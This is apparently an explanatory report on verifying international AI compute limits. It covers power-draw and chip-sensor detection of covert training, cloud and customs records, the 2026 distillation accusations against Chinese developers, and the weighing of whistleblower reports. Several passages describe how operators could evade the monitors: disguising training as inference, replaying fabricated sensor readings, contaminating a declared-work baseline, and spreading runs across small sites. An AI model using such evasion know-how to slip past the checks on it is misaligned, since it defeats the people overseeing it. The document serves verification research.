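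A forged reply is much more incriminating, because a broken chip doesn't produce a valid signature from the wrong place. If a server in Singapore gets a reply signed with one key within a thousandth of a second, and a minute later a server in Frankfurt gets one signed with the same key just as quickly, someone has copied the key. This proves tampering, but the culprit could be the operator, a reseller or somebody with access to the keys at the manufacturer. It also doesn't show what the chips are doing.

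### Why training has a rhythm

Large training runs leave a regular pattern in a site's power use because the chips have to keep in step. In each round, every chip processes its share of the data and calculates how the model's internal numbers should change. The chips then exchange and combine their results before starting the next round. They draw about 30 percent less power during the exchange than while calculating, and the cycle repeats about once a second. Since every chip has to wait for the slowest, the power draw of thousands of chips rises and falls together.

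During inference, requests arrive at different times, so variations in the chips' power draw mostly cancel out. Suppose the fictional building has 7,000 chips and each one's draw varies by 200 watts. The site's total draw would swing by 1.4 megawatts if the chips varied in step, but by only about 17 kilowatts if they varied independently, because the sum of independent variations grows with the square root of the number of chips.

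Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether a meter on the whole site's supply could detect this rhythm. The rhythm is harder to track because its frequency drifts as chips overheat or network links slow down. Their detector cuts a five-minute recording into overlapping 16-second pieces, measures the strength of each frequency in each piece, and searches for a strong frequency that changes only slowly from one piece to the next. Sonar operators use similar methods to follow a ship's engine noise, and physicists use them to search for gravitational waves.

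When the operator did not try to hide, the detector caught 96 percent of training runs with the most erratic rhythm tested and every run with a steadier one. It used five-minute windows and had a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. A simpler test that looks for a fixed frequency caught 98 percent of runs with a perfectly steady rhythm but only 23 percent when the rhythm wandered moderately.

The meter can be simple, but it must take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, detection fell to 33 percent. An ordinary electricity meter that records consumption every 15 or 30 minutes would be useless for this. The verifier also has to own the meter and protect it from tampering, so the method is much better suited to finding hidden workloads in known data centres than to finding hidden facilities.

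### What a ratio of 96 is worth

The likelihood ratio follows directly from the two rates:

0.96 / 0.01 = 96

The researchers modelled an innocent alternative in which the same data centre runs inference instead of the main training run, with a few small training jobs in the background. An alarm is 96 times as likely if the site is doing the main training run as it is under that alternative.

The power readings for both innocent and guilty sites were simulated. The training part of the simulation uses published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues had to build the inference part themselves and did not check it against real recordings. The 1 percent false-alarm rate is also uncertain, because they set the threshold so that at most two of 200 innocent recordings would trigger an alarm. With so few recordings, the true rate could easily be 2 or 3 percent, which would reduce the ratio to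 between 32 and 48.

The larger problem is that other loads have regular rhythms too. In a related test, the researchers tried three classifiers on five loads other than training, including a power controller that switches in a regular cycle, a repetitive program unrelated to AI, and inference with requests arriving at regular intervals. Each classifier flagged at least 97 percent of the recordings of every load. The likelihood ratio between training and a load like these is therefore about 1, so an alarm gives the verifier no reason to favor one explanation over the other.

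For a real site, the verifier has to average the false-alarm rate over all the innocent explanations. Suppose it manages to meter the fictional building's supply line and gets an alarm. It thinks that, if the charge is false, there is a 5 percent chance that the building contains machinery with a cycle of about a second, and that everything else would behave like the simulated inference:

0.95 x 0.01 + 0.05 x 1.00 = 0.06

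0.96 / 0.06 = 16

If the chance of such machinery is 20 percent, the ratio falls below 5. Making the charge against the building as likely as not required a ratio of 99, so it matters a great deal whether the right figure is 96, 16 or 5, and that depends more on knowledge of factories than on the quality of the meter. Kimpson and colleagues suggest that a verifier could keep a list of each site's known rhythms, as physicists do for their gravitational-wave detectors. However, making the list would require access to the site, and an operator who knew what was on it could try to exploit it.

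### What concealment costs

The researchers also simulated operators who knew exactly how the detector worked and tried to evade it. The strongest concealment they tested hid training in up to 73 percent of five-minute windows. But a training run lasts much longer than five minutes, so the verifier can combine weak evidence from many windows over a day. With the false-alarm rate set at 0.1 percent for the whole day, the test detected at least 87 percent of these runs. It raised three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days without covert training, close to the intended rate.

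Nearly all the runs that went undetected for the day would probably have escaped this test however long it continued. A verifier therefore can't assume that another month of clean readings makes a site much less suspicious. Some data centres also smooth their power draw to protect the electricity grid, and enough smoothing would remove the rhythm even if nobody was trying to hide anything.

Concealment took much more compute, though. In experiments with a small language model, an operator using the two most effective methods needed 93 percent to 267 percent more compute to train it to the same standard. At those rates, 41 days of work in the fictional building would take between 79 and 150 days, giving inspectors and informants more time to notice it. The model had only 30 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that training changes, so the increase for a leading model could be quite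 different.

### Measurements at the chip

The signal is clearer closer to the chip. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 and took about 10 million readings a second. They recorded 17 openly available models in training and inference, along with 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier correctly labeled 97 percent of five-second recordings as training, inference or non-AI work, including recordings of models it had not seen before. The most distinctive moment was the update step, when the chip changes the model's weights, because memory speed limits this step and the chip draws less power.

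Unlike the simulated meter readings, these recordings came from a real chip. Gargiulo and Kulp also tried four ways of disguising training as inference. Their classifier caught three of them at least 99 percent of the time, even when it hadn't been trained on that disguise. It caught the fourth, which was the hardest, 48 to 88 percent of the time, and at least 98 percent of the time when they added a rule that detects the update. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 percent in the four models for which they published slowdowns.

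Rahman and Tajdari used the sensors built into Nvidia chips, which measure power, temperature, memory use and similar quantities once a second. They tested nine types of chip on 162 different workloads, many of them disguised. The classifier detected 98.9 percent of training and had a false-alarm rate of 3.06 percent, so its likelihood ratio is about 32, a third of the site meter's 96. Its overall accuracy was higher than the site meter's, at 98.2 percent compared with 96 percent, but accuracy combines missed training and false alarms into one figure.

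The result for the hardest disguises was much worse. Some of the simulated evaders had studied the classifier's inner workings, and it recognised only 43 to 87 percent of their work when the disguise was new to it. If the false-alarm rate stayed the same, an alarm would still be worth something in these cases, but silence would be worth very little:

| Test | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | An alarm multiplies the odds by | No alarm divides the odds by |
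|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site meter, five minutes, no concealment | 96% | 1% | 96 | 25 |
| Site meter, one day, strongest concealment | 87% | 0.1% | 870 | 8 |
| Chip's own sensors, all workloads | 98.9% | 3.06% | 32 | 88 |
| Chip's own sensors, hardest new disguise | 43% | 3.06% | 14 | 1.7 |

The last column matters to a government that wants to show it isn't training covertly. Clean readings from the chip's sensors cut the odds of training by a factor of 88 if the operator is doing nothing unusual, but by less than 2 if it is using the best disguise. The verifier doesn't know which applies. The site meter's ratios also assume the simulated alternative to training, so the ratio of 870 doesn't protect against a false positive from a machine that isn't training but happens to have a similar rhythm.

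Another weakness of the built-in sensors is that the operator's own software reads them. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that this software could fabricate readings or replay old ones from permitted work. Rahman and Tajdari accept that their results hold only if the hardware protects the readings from tampering. An external probe avoids this problem, but someone has to install it on the chip and guard it, so neither method helps much with a building the verifier can't enter.

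These classifiers all learned from examples of training. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a monitor that instead records the work an operator has declared and flags anything different. On one H200 with a small model, the monitor caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. The chip was idle for more than eight of those hours, so the false-alarm rate on a busy chip is uncertain. Even at the measured rate, 7,000 chips would produce about 800 false alarms an hour.

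An alarm from this monitor means that the work was undeclared, but the work may not be training. Undeclared work unrelated to AI kept the monitor in alarm 99.8 percent of the time. If an agreement requires operators to declare every job, undeclared work could itself be a breach. If the agreement only limits training, the alarm is a reason to ask questions. Kimpson compares it to an anomaly in a nuclear inspection, which may turn out to be an honest mistake.

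The monitor can also fail without anyone noticing. If some training happens while the inspectors are recording the declared work, the monitor may classify training as normal from then on and raise no alarms. Kimpson recommends that inspectors supervise the recording, repeat it on several days and later test the monitor with training they arrange themselves.

### From training to a run over the limit

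An alarm at the meter or the chip doesn't show how large the training run was. At the speed assumed earlier, the fictional building's 7,000 H100s would perform about 2.4 x 10^23 operations in a day, around a fortieth of the limit in its agreement. Even certain proof of a full day's training would therefore not establish the third element. The verifier would have to show that one run continued for about 41 days. A series of alarms over six weeks could equally come from several shorter runs, each within the limit.

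Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that total electricity consumption gives only a loose limit on the amount of computing done. On an Nvidia A100, the energy per operation ranged from about 0.8 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mostly on the number format the chip was using, so the same amount of electricity could support very different amounts of computing.

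Researchers calculated how much hidden work could escape notice at a data centre whose declared work the verifier had already confirmed. In the worst case, total energy use could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the chips' full capacity in the declared format. The figure can exceed 1 because the hidden work may use a faster format. Extra checks, such as rerunning the declared work under the same conditions, reduced the figure to 0.059, or about 6 percent of that capacity.

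If that 6 percent also applied to a declared site with 7,000 H100s, a hidden run would need at least nine months to reach 10^25 operations. It could reach 10^24, the strictest proposed limit, in about four weeks.

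## Records from cloud providers, AI companies and chip sellers

Power meters and chip sensors can detect training, but they don't identify the customer. Usually, someone sold or rented out the chips and kept records for billing, tax or customs. A verifier trying to name the operator will normally start with those records, which sometimes also help estimate the size of the run.

### What a cloud provider can see

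A cloud provider rents out the computers in its data centres. It collects what it needs to send bills and keep the machines running.

| Record | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Name and identity documents | Who opened the account | Who uses it |
| Payments | Which card or bank account paid | Whose money it was |
| Chip-hours | The most computing the customer can have done | Whether any of it was training |
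| Network traffic | Volume, timing and destination | The content, if encrypted |
| Cluster size and chip activity | Whether many chips worked together, and roughly at what | Whether they trained one model or several |

Providers don't normally look at a customer's data or models, and contracts or encryption often prevent them from doing so.

The most useful entry for a compute limit is chip-hours. At the speed assumed earlier, an H100 performs about 1.44 x 10^18 useful operations an hour, so a limit of 10^25 works out at:

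10^25 / (1.44 x 10^18) = 6.9 million chip-hours

At an assumed price of $2.50 an hour, the bill would be about $17 million. A customer who bought only a million chip-hours can't have reached the limit on that provider's machines, even at five times the assumed speed. A customer who bought ten million may have exceeded it, or may instead have trained several smaller models or run a popular chatbot. Invoices are therefore much more useful for ruling out a violation than for proving one, and they rule it out only if the customer wasn't also renting elsewhere.

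### Know-your-customer rules

Banks have to check who their customers are, and several governance proposals would extend that duty to cloud providers. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made American providers verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The reporting requirement relied on President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, before the department had finalised the rule.

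The November 2026 rule on rented computing power creates a more indirect duty, because somebody has to find out who ultimately owns a data centre's customers. American export law also treats being aware that something is highly probable as knowing it, so not asking is risky. But the resulting records would identify the customer without showing how much training it did.

Identity checks can also point to a real person who has nothing to do with the work. Lawfare describes agents who travel to low-income countries and recruit people to complete in-person verification for Chinese users of American AI models.

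### One buyer behind many accounts

Suppose a developer needs 6.9 million chip-hours over two months and spreads them across 20 accounts. Each account rents about 240 chips, which wouldn't look odd for a start-up. To find the run, the provider has to work out that the same developer controls all 20 accounts.

The best public evidence on using company records to attribute covert training comes from companies that sell access to models, not chips. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. Many requests came through proxy services, which resell access and hide where a request originated.

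Anthropic linked the accounts it attributed to DeepSeek through shared payment methods, identical patterns of use and coordinated timing. This showed that the accounts belonged together, but not who ran them. Anthropic identified DeepSeek by tracing request metadata, the technical details attached to each request, to particular researchers there. In Moonshot's case, the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. In MiniMax's case, the timing also fitted the company's published product plans, and when Anthropic released a new model, nearly half the traffic moved to it within 24 hours. A rival developer would switch that quickly, but so would many keen customers, so the metadata is stronger evidence.

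Unusually heavy use sometimes reveals a covert campaign. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a campaign it attributes to Alibaba that peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. US security agencies advise providers to watch for accounts that run around the clock or reach their maximum usage as soon as they open, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). Those checks would have missed part of a campaign that OpenAI discovered in July. It involved 16,000 requests over two days from more than 4,000 users, or about four each, according to Hindustan Times' *Chinese AI giants DeepSeek, Moonshot used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, so no single account would have attracted attention.

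Linking accounts can also group unrelated people together. Lawfare lists professors, students and hobbyists among the users of the Chinese proxies. Anthropic found one proxy network that managed more than 20,000 accounts and mixed distillation with unrelated requests. It also found that some of the accounts it associated with Alibaba carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. A shared payment card may therefore identify only the reseller. If a verifier attributed all of a reseller's chip-hours to one developer, it could mistake several legal training runs for one illegal run.

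Company ownership may establish who is behind a reseller, but the link can be hard to find. Anthropic reports that MiniMax ran a proxy service through a shell company with no obvious connection to MiniMax. The service sold access only to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and Anthropic infers that it was meant to collect training data. The choice of models supports that inference, although a reseller might also sell only the models its customers most wanted.

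### Spreading a run over many sites

A developer that buys its own chips can avoid cloud accounts and divide the training among small sites. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, modelled a method that addresses the usual objection that chips in different buildings can't exchange data fast enough. Each site trains its own copy of the model for a while before the sites combine their results. In the modelled run, every site stays within 16 H100-equivalents, the registration threshold in the draft by Scher and colleagues, and training takes about two years.

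| Training achieved (operations) | Sites | Chips | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 2 | 32 | $1.6 million |
| 10^25 | 34 | 544 | $31 million |
| 3.8 x 10^25 | 625 | 31,250 | $441 million |
| 10^26 | 4,706 | 75,296 | $3.8 billion |

The first column gives the equivalent amount of ordinary training in one place. Training across separate sites is less efficient, so the chips in the second row would have to perform about 2.7 x 10^25 operations to match 10^25 at a single site. A rule should specify which of these figures applies. The estimates are also extrapolations, because the largest published run of this kind used 4.8 x 10^23 operations, about a twentieth of the second row's 10^25.

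Internet records would help little. Rahman calculates that each site needs less than 40 megabits a second, below the average American household's upload speed, and the operator could disguise its traffic pattern. Purchase records are more promising. Rahman compares the purchases to bank deposits that a criminal splits up to stay below a reporting threshold. Investigators can detect this splitting by looking at the deposits together.

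How well that works depends heavily on the limit. Orders worth $3.8 billion would be hard to hide in a market economy. But $31 million spread over 34 sites is only about $900,000 a site, and different companies could place the orders over many months. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), an earlier summary of the research, expected such a network to need tens of thousands of sites, and therefore many technicians who might report it. A network of 34 sites would involve far fewer invoices and far fewer potential informants.

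Rahman recommends that a registration rule count memory as well as speed, because some older chips have a lot of memory for their speed and can hold a larger model at each site. With a limit of 1,280 gigabytes per site, a 10^25 run would cost about 50% more and need about five times as many sites to produce a model of the same quality. The run would still be possible, but it would leave more records.

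### Following chips through sales and customs

Smuggling investigators start with a particular order rather than a count of a whole country's chips. They compare the seller's invoice, the exporter's customs declaration, and the records of who paid and who received the goods. A smuggler can forge any one of these, but making them all agree is difficult because different organisations hold them.

Buyers' procurement records are sometimes public. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* examined Chinese procurement contracts from July 2025 to January 2026 and found that universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted chips, worth about $1.7 million. Buyers often included the chips in large orders with many other products. In one contract, a state-owned institute ordered four Nvidia A100s from a supplier that was not an authorised Nvidia distributor. Another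 published example is a tender that the university had not yet awarded, so it is evidence that the university wanted the chips but not that it received them.

A prosecution gives a better idea of what documents can prove. In October 2025 Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, and his company Hao Global pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful exports. According to the US Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Texas, Hsu and others had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips in about eight months.

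The prosecutors' public account rests mainly on shipping papers and bank transfers. The papers misclassified the goods and concealed their final recipients, and investigators used the transfers to trace more than $50 million back to China. An exporter might misclassify one shipment by mistake, but a long run of errors is much harder to explain that way when the money comes from the country the papers omit. In a related case, prosecutors alleged that workers in American warehouses had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an apparently fictitious company.

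At Rahman's price of $25,000 per H100, $160 million would buy about 6,400 chips, almost enough to fill the fictional building. The guilty pleas would support only the first element of a covert training charge and perhaps part of the fourth.

In the fictional country, suppose the verifier obtains a distributor's sales records. Three small companies with the same director bought 4,000 AI chips, and one of them pays the suspected building's electricity bill. The analysts think they would find a trail like this for 20 percent of secret training sites and 2 percent of the other buildings on their list, some of which may house smuggled chips serving paying customers. (These numbers are invented too.) The likelihood ratio is 10, which by itself would raise the probability that the charge is true from 1 percent to about 9 percent. The 2 percent matters most because, among nearly 200 other buildings,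 about four would have the same sort of trail.

### The distillation advisory of September 2026

The largest public accusation based on such records concerns distillation. On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) accused six Chinese companies of systematically copying American models. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of tokens, the word fragments that models process, through millions of requests since at least late 2024.

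The advisory lists 12 American models and nine kinds of ability or data as DeepSeek's targets, but it doesn't say how many accounts or requests were involved or how the agencies traced the requests to the company. The figures and linking methods come from Anthropic and OpenAI. In February OpenAI told a congressional committee that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had used third-party routers to mask their source, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI accuses DeepSeek of unfairly extracting results from US AI models*.

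The advisory's dates are also wrong for one of the 12 models. According to the advisory, DeepSeek distilled them between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but Anthropic didn't release Claude Sonnet 4.5 until the end of September 2025, eight months after the original R1. The agencies may have had later versions of V3 in mind, but the dates would still be wrong.

Another of the agencies' allegations, that Moonshot took significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model, lacks support in Anthropic's own September report. Anthropic wrote that only one distillation case involved its Fable or Mythos models. It described Zhipu, the company behind Z.AI, trying Fable and giving up, and its account of Moonshot mentions only Opus, another Claude model. The agencies may have had other evidence.

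Anthropic's logs are direct evidence that certain accounts sent certain requests. They are only indirect evidence of which company was behind the accounts and whether it trained a model on the answers. Training is a fairly safe inference when accounts ask for written-out reasoning in a fixed format millions of times. But not every exchange was training data. Anthropic found that Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly forwarded their own customers' questions to Claude and presented its answers as their own models'. Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges for training, but the 23 million exchanges attributed to it between May and July are probably more than it trained on.

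The agencies go further and infer from the campaigns' scale and sophistication that distillation is the "critical core" of the companies' model development. Scale alone can't establish that, and Just Security notes that outsiders have difficulty measuring how much a campaign adds to a model's abilities. Chinese industry sources quoted in Mediafax's *China își antrenează modelele AI cu răspunsurile ChatGPT* also credit better algorithms and model designs.

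Anthropic reports that SenseTime, another Chinese developer, used Claude to write its distillation software and to launch and monitor training runs, so Anthropic could observe activity much closer to training itself. A secret laboratory whose engineers relied on a foreign coding assistant might expose itself in the same way.

### Distillation and compute limits

None of this would establish a breach of a compute limit. The American companies' complaint is that rivals broke their terms of use, and a developer can do that with very little computing. As a rule of thumb, which Rahman also uses, training takes six operations per parameter for each token. Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of Claude's answers, a generous reading of the agencies' "billions":

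6 x 10^11 x 10^11 = 6 x 10^22 operations

A thousand H100s could do that in under two days. That much compute is below even the limit of 10^23 that Scher and colleagues propose for further training of an existing model. The model's original training might have been far over a limit, but the distillation records wouldn't show it. A developer could also break a compute limit without sending any requests to an American model.

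### "Likely with Chinese government awareness"

The agencies add that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". Payment cards and request metadata can lead investigators to a company's staff, but they don't show what a ministry knew. The claim of government awareness needs separate evidence, such as official correspondence, and its own probability estimate. In American intelligence reports, "likely" usually means 55 to 80 percent, which would leave a 20 to 45 percent chance that the government did not know.

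Knowing about a company's conduct is also a weaker charge against a state than directing it, and doesn't normally make the conduct attributable to the state. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* describes the practice as tacitly encouraged but not directed by Beijing. News reports can easily blur this distinction. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) opens by summarizing an April White House memo as referring to "China-backed actors", but then says the memo accuses actors that are mostly China-based.

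Some public facts bear on whether Beijing knew about the conduct. Mediafax, summarising a Reuters investigation, reports that a Chinese government programme published in January supports distillation in industry, without calling for the use of American models. American officials raised the allegation with Chinese counterparts in Chengdu in July, so Beijing knew about it from then on. That doesn't show that Beijing knew about the conduct in 2024 or 2025.

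### China's reply

China's Ministry of Commerce called the advisory "groundless" the next day. It accused Washington of double standards and of using distillation as a pretext for industrial monopoly, according to The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*. The Foreign Ministry said China's progress came from self-reliance in science and technology. Moonshot declined to comment on the advisory but has previously denied building its models through distillation, according to International Business Times UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*.

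In July, after an earlier accusation against Moonshot, the ministry had already rejected the claim that Chinese companies had distilled American models, while also arguing that distillation was widespread in both countries, according to a note in CSET's translation, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. The second argument has some support, since Elon Musk has admitted that xAI used OpenAI's output for training, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*. But it concerns whether distillation is wrong, not whether the six companies did what the agencies allege. At the Chengdu talks, Chinese officials said they were willing to act in cases of proven theft, according to Mediafax. Testing that offer would require giving them evidence they could check.

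### Interests, missing logs and confidentiality

The companies providing the evidence have a stake in how governments respond to it. Anthropic used its February report to argue for export controls on chips, and cheap Chinese models threaten both its business and OpenAI's. That is a reason to examine the steps where the two companies used judgement, such as deciding which requests counted as distillation, though not a reason to think they invented the evidence. Cloud providers and chip sellers may have the opposite bias, since a finding against a large customer could cost them revenue and expose them to penalties. A verifier should be equally cautious when they say nothing happened.

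Logs may also be missing for reasons unrelated to covert training. Providers delete old records to save money or protect privacy, and some promise not to keep content at all. In a separate case involving biological research, Anthropic found a platform that used such a provider to hide what its users were asking. An empty log is therefore weak evidence of innocence unless the provider can show it was recording at the time.

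The surviving records are difficult for others to check because they are confidential. International Business Times UK points out that nobody has independently published server logs, account records or training data to support the latest allegations, which concern OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Publishing such evidence would do harm, because the requests that Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded included surveillance footage, working passwords and other customers' private data, and a full description of the linking method would help the next operator avoid it.

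A verifier could ask to inspect the records in private, but it would still need to know how often the linking method is wrong. Anthropic reports "high confidence" in its attributions but gives no error rate. The verifier could measure the rate with a blind test. It would open 200 accounts through the same resellers, run 100 of them as a single customer and give the other 100 to unrelated users, then ask the provider to find the group. If the provider included five of the unrelated accounts, its false-alarm rate would be about 5 percent.

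## Intelligence and human reports

Company records rarely show who ordered a training run, so the verifier usually needs a person who heard the order or a copy of a message about it. Human sources and intercepted messages can provide evidence about any element of the charge, though one source seldom covers them all.

| Source | What it can best establish | Common weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Employee who comes forward | Chips, training or the size of the run, depending on the job | Sees only part of the project |
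| Recruited agent | The operator, and the state's role if the agent is senior enough | Earns money by continuing to report |
| Defector | The same, up to the day of leaving | Ageing information; a wish to seem valuable |
| Intercepted message | Orders, payments, progress reports | Vague wording; staged or faked messages |
| Interview with a researcher | Whether the declared work matches what the staff did | Rehearsed answers; fear of the employer |

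Baker and colleagues list the staff who would know about different violations. A hidden workload involves researchers, the data centre's managers and the officials who approved it. A hidden facility also involves builders, maintenance workers, guards, suppliers and accountants, so more people could reveal it. But an electrician may know only that the building is full of servers. Researchers are more likely to know how large the run is, and perhaps only a few officials know the state's role.

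The chance of a report also depends on how many people work on the project. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, mostly leaving out data centre staff and suppliers. If each of 287 people independently had a 1 percent chance of reporting a violation (an invented figure), the chance of at least one report would be 94 percent. For a team of 30, it would be only 26 percent. The absence of reports is therefore fairly good evidence against a large secret project but very weak evidence against a small one. Real employees aren't independent, since the same employer vets and watches them all. Projects will also need fewer people as AI systems take over more of the engineering.

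Proving that a state directed a training run depends on human evidence, because a chip's power use doesn't show who gave the order. No satellite image could satisfy the International Court of Justice's "effective control" test. In *Espionage in Our AI Future*, Mulligan (2026) lists foreign leaders' intentions among the information that only human sources may be able to obtain. Mulligan is a former CIA case officer defending the value of that profession, and an intercepted order might be equally good evidence. But he also argues that intercepts may be less trustworthy than before, because a government could use AI to generate ten fake phone calls for every real one. Without an insider to say which calls took place, an eavesdropper who picked up one of them would have a 1 in 11 chance of hearing a real conversation.

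An international verifier would probably have to get much of its intelligence and human reports from governments. Baker and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies, and that states would be reluctant to let an international body spy on them. A government with its own interest in the outcome may therefore give the verifier a summary of what an unnamed person said.

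### What to ask about a report

Suppose a man tells the verifier that he is an electrician, that he worked in the fictional building for three months, and that its owners are secretly training an enormous AI model.

The verifier should first check whether a human source had access to the site. Payroll records or an accurate description of the switch room would help to show that he was there. The verifier should then ask how he learned each fact. If he saw the servers himself but heard about the training from an engineer, he is a first-hand witness to the chips but only a second-hand witness to the training, and he may know nothing about its size. Recording all this only as "source confirms illegal training run" would omit most of the useful information.

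A source with a good record may still be unreliable. An agent may have been right nine times out of ten because most of their reports were about things that were easy to find out. Intelligence services that run double agents also let them pass on true but harmless information so that the other side will believe them later.

The same motive can lead a source to give a true report or a false one. According to Mulligan, agents invent information because they have lost their access, fear being dropped, want more money or are working for the other side. An employee with a grudge might exaggerate, but might also be the only person angry enough to tell the truth. Mulligan adds that many people who work in AI are uneasy about where it is heading. This could make them more willing to come forward, and perhaps quicker to assume that an unexplained project is a forbidden one.

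Sincere people can also pass on a false story. A rival government, or a manager testing for leaks, could arrange for the electrician to hear about a training run that doesn't exist. Asking him whether he is telling the truth wouldn't help, because he would believe the story.

AI is making it easier to fabricate reports. The Iraqi informant known as Curveball made up his account of mobile weapons laboratories without AI, but Mulligan points out that a fabricator can now give a language model the names of colleagues, an organisation chart and some earlier reports, and have it write a plausible new one. Faking photographs and documents convincingly used to require an intelligence agency's help, so having convincing ones was some evidence that a source was genuine. They are weaker evidence now that anyone can fake them. Intelligence services still can't ignore strangers who turn up with a story.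 Mulligan writes that most are fabricators, disturbed, planted or otherwise of no use, but that many of the most valuable agents began this way.

### The Admiralty grades

NATO forces summarise their answers to some of these questions with a letter grade for the source and a number grade for the information. This system is often called the Admiralty Code, after the British naval department that devised it.

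| Source | Information |
|---|---|
| A: completely reliable | 1: confirmed by other sources |
| B: usually reliable | 2: probably true |
| C: fairly reliable | 3: possibly true |
| D: not usually reliable | 4: doubtful |
| E: unreliable | 5: improbable |
| F: reliability cannot be judged | 6: truth cannot be judged |

Officers are supposed to choose the letter and number separately, because a source's reliability doesn't determine whether a particular report is true. In practice, they tend to let one grade determine the other. In a US Army field exercise that J. D. Baker, McKendry and Mace studied in 1968, the two grades matched (A1, B2, C3 and so on) in 87 percent of rated reports. B2 alone made up 74 percent, so that grade did little to distinguish one report from another.

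*Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence* (Samet, 1975) tested how 37 army captains on an intelligence course understood the scales for source reliability and report accuracy. Samet gave them a rating on one scale and asked how likely each possible rating on the other was. Ten captains treated the two ratings as unrelated, as the army's manual required, while the other 27 expected them to match. When he asked directly, 24 of the 37 said they could not truly judge the two independently.

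The captains may have been right. The manual defined the number as the probability that the information was true in the light of everything else known, and who supplied the information is surely relevant to that. But if an officer wrote "2" mainly because the source was a "B", a later reader who treats the letter and the number as separate reasons for belief counts the same reason twice.

The captains also disagreed about what the words meant. For information graded "possibly true", with no grade for the source, their estimates of the chance that it was true ranged from 40 to 80 percent. On average, they gave an A1 report a 96 percent chance of being true, a B2 report 81 percent and a C3 report 60 percent. Samet suggested replacing the two grades with a single numerical probability, although only 21 of the captains wanted a single scale.

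A whistleblower who has never reported anything before is graded F, and if the verifier has nothing to compare the story with, the information is graded 6. F6 means that neither the source's reliability nor the information's accuracy can be judged, not that the source is unreliable and the information improbable. Yet when Samet told the captains that a source was an F, the 27 who linked the scales thought the information was more than twice as likely to have been graded "improbable" as "confirmed". The first person to reveal a secret training site would probably start with the grade that readers are most inclined to dismiss.

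### From a grade to a likelihood ratio

The 81 percent that Samet's captains gave to a B2 report can't be used as a likelihood ratio, because it is a final probability that ignores how likely the event was beforehand. Raising the probability for the fictional building from 1 percent to 81 percent would take a likelihood ratio of about 420, and hardly any human report is that good.

To calculate the ratio, the verifier has to estimate how often a report like this would appear if the charge were true and how often it would appear if the charge were false. A rating of "usually reliable" doesn't give either figure, but the verifier can estimate both from past cases if the agent has a long record. Suppose an agent correctly identified eight out of ten secret AI sites and wrongly accused one out of 20 innocent ones. The ratio would be 80 percent divided by 5 percent, or 16.

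The electrician has no record, so the verifier has to consider how such tips arise. All the figures here are invented. Its analysts think that if a building on their list of 200 really housed an illegal training run, there would be a 15 percent chance of someone like him coming forward within a year. They also look at 1,000 similar buildings that inspectors have visited and cleared, and find that ten of them had been the subject of a comparable tip, a rate of 1 percent. Six of the ten tips came from honest people who had mistaken some other kind of computing for training, three from people who had made up the story, and one from a foreign intelligence service. So:

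0.15 / 0.01 = 15

(1 / 99) x 15 = 15 / 99, or a probability of 13 percent

Counting buildings gives the same answer. Across the whole list, the analysts should expect roughly two tips a year about buildings where no covert training is happening and 0.3 about buildings where it is.

The verifier then asks the electrician about the wiring inside, and his answers match confidential plans held by the electricity company. If a genuine witness would always pass this test and a fabricator never would, the false tips fall from 1 percent to 0.7 percent. The ratio rises to 21 and the probability to 18 percent. The improvement is small because the check rules out only invented stories, and an honest electrician who had misunderstood what the servers were for would also pass.

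His evidence that the building contains AI chips is much stronger, since several of the mistaken witnesses were right about the chips. To learn much more about whether training took place, the verifier needs someone who worked on the model or a measurement that distinguishes training from other computing.

### Channels for whistleblowers

Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to be the most effective ways of finding covert projects. Most proposals include anonymous reporting channels, but an employee under close surveillance may not be able to use one safely. Baker and colleagues suggest that companies regularly send relevant staff to a nearby office that the verifier controls. Every visit would last the same length of time, so the employer couldn't tell who had something to report.

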